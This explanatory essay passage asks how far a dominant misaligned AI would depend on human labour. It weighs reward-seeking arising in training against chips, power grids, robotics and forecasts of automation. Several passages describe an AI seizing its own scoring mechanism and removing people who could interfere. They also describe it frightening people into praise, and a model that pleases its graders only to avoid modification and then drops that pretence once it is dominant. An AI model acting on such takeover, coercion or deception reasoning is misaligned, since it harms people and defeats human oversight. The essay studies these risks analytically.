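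Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical account of why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts, divided equally among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten kinds, but only 100 if there are a hundred. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts. Sincerely trying to do what the developers intended can also help wherever the grader scores that correctly, so variety alone doesn't determine which of the two a model learns.

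If a dominant AI did want the highest possible score, it would have very little interest in what people produced. Unlike tax revenue, a score often has a maximum, and an AI that had reached it would gain nothing from a richer country. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the scoring itself. If it succeeded, it would only need to keep running the computer that recorded the score. This would give it a stake in stability, but it would need human workers only as long as they maintained the computer and its power supply.

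Such an AI might need fewer resources than a paperclip maximiser. If a few power stations and some spare parts could keep its score at the maximum, it would have less use for everyone's land. But it might keep using resources to make its score slightly more secure, like Bostrom's AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips. It would also have an obvious reason to remove people who could interfere with the computer.

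An AI that wanted approval from real people would need some of them alive. It might treat them well, since contented people are easier to please. It could also keep only a small group who approved of everything, or frighten people into praising it. It would have a stake in what people said, which reflects how well they live only if they are free to complain.

A model may also seek reward as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake. The difference would be important if the model became dominant, because a model that had pleased its graders only to protect another aim would have no reason to keep pleasing them once they had no power over it. Whether it needed human production would then depend on that other aim, which its good behaviour in training would have hidden.

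Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several aims that training might favour because they lead to success in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Wanting as many users as possible might be another such aim. An AI with that aim would have a stronger interest than a reward-seeker in keeping people around, unless it valued other machines equally as users.

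### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measure of AI's ability to do whole jobs. It uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, including animated videos, architectural drawings and computer games. Half had taken the professional more than about 11 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

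In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That was about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 41 per cent figure applies only to the projects in the index, not to all work or even all remote work. The index leaves out projects that require working in a team or talking with the client, and it includes a lot of design and video work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020) estimated that people could do only 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, so most jobs are outside its scope.

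The index is also a poor guide to what a dominant AI would need, because it includes work that only people want, such as games and animated videos. An AI that wanted zinc would depend on people to supply the zinc and keep its computers running, and much of that work is physical.

### Chips, power and repairs

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, employs more than 80,000 people.

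An AI that lost these workers could keep running for a time on the processors it had. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 model, gives some idea of how long. In 54 days of training on 16,384 processors, faulty processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If each interruption meant a dead processor, about 9 per cent would fail in a year, and half would be gone after roughly seven years without repairs or replacements. Technicians can get many of them working again, so the true loss is probably slower.

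Electricity is a more urgent need. Power lines come down in storms, and gas plants need fuel and maintenance. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, more than 40,000 workers helped restore power. An AI that took control today would therefore have to keep many people alive and working, along with the farmers, drivers and doctors they rely on.

A dominant AI would have more reason to treat some of the people it depended on well than others. The engineers who build and adjust chip-printing machines need years of training, and a resentful one could do damage that was hard to trace. Clearing a site or digging a cable trench depends much less on goodwill, and a guard can see whether someone is doing it.

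Robots already do a lot of factory work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most repeat a few movements in a space arranged for them. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used robots to build other robots, sometimes with nobody on the factory floor, though people elsewhere make many of the parts.

General-purpose robots are newer. In 2025, robots from the company Figure spent months loading metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The same year, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they still made mistakes. Repairing a substation after a storm is much harder than either task, because the damage differs each time and a mistake can be very expensive.

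### When an AI economy could run without people

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how machines might take over physical work once AI can do all mental work. At first AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robots and factories build more of themselves, doubling in number about once a year even with present physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

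People would be very valuable to a dominant AI in the first stage, but mainly for physical labor. A worker who hears each instruction through an earpiece doesn't need to understand the job.

The estimate of a one-year doubling time assumes that robots can do the work, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts they will be able to soon. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training robots mostly on video, which leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and nobody has collected comparable data for robots. An AI that was better than people at research might solve this problem quickly, but it would still have to build and test hands in the physical world.

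Supply chains could also slow the doubling. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to full production, and a new mine typically takes more than 15 years from discovery to first output. Exploration, permits and finance account for much of that time for a mine, and a dominant AI could ignore the permits. It could also settle for older chips that are easier to make. But if the supply of one essential material took ten years to expand, doubling everything else would be of limited use.

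Published forecasts of when machines could replace human workers vary widely. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a misaligned AI works alongside humans until robots can run the economy, then kills the humans in 2030. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that researchers' forecasts depend on wording as much as language models' patience does. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI.

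A dominant AI could stop depending on people before machines could do every job. Most people work to feed, house, heal or entertain other people, and the AI could do without that work once it no longer needed the people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had a million capable robots and needed 50 million to run its own mines, factories and power stations. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would have enough in less than six years. If the number doubled every three years, it would take about 17 years. In the faster case, children under 12 when the AI took power wouldn't reach working age in time to be useful to it.
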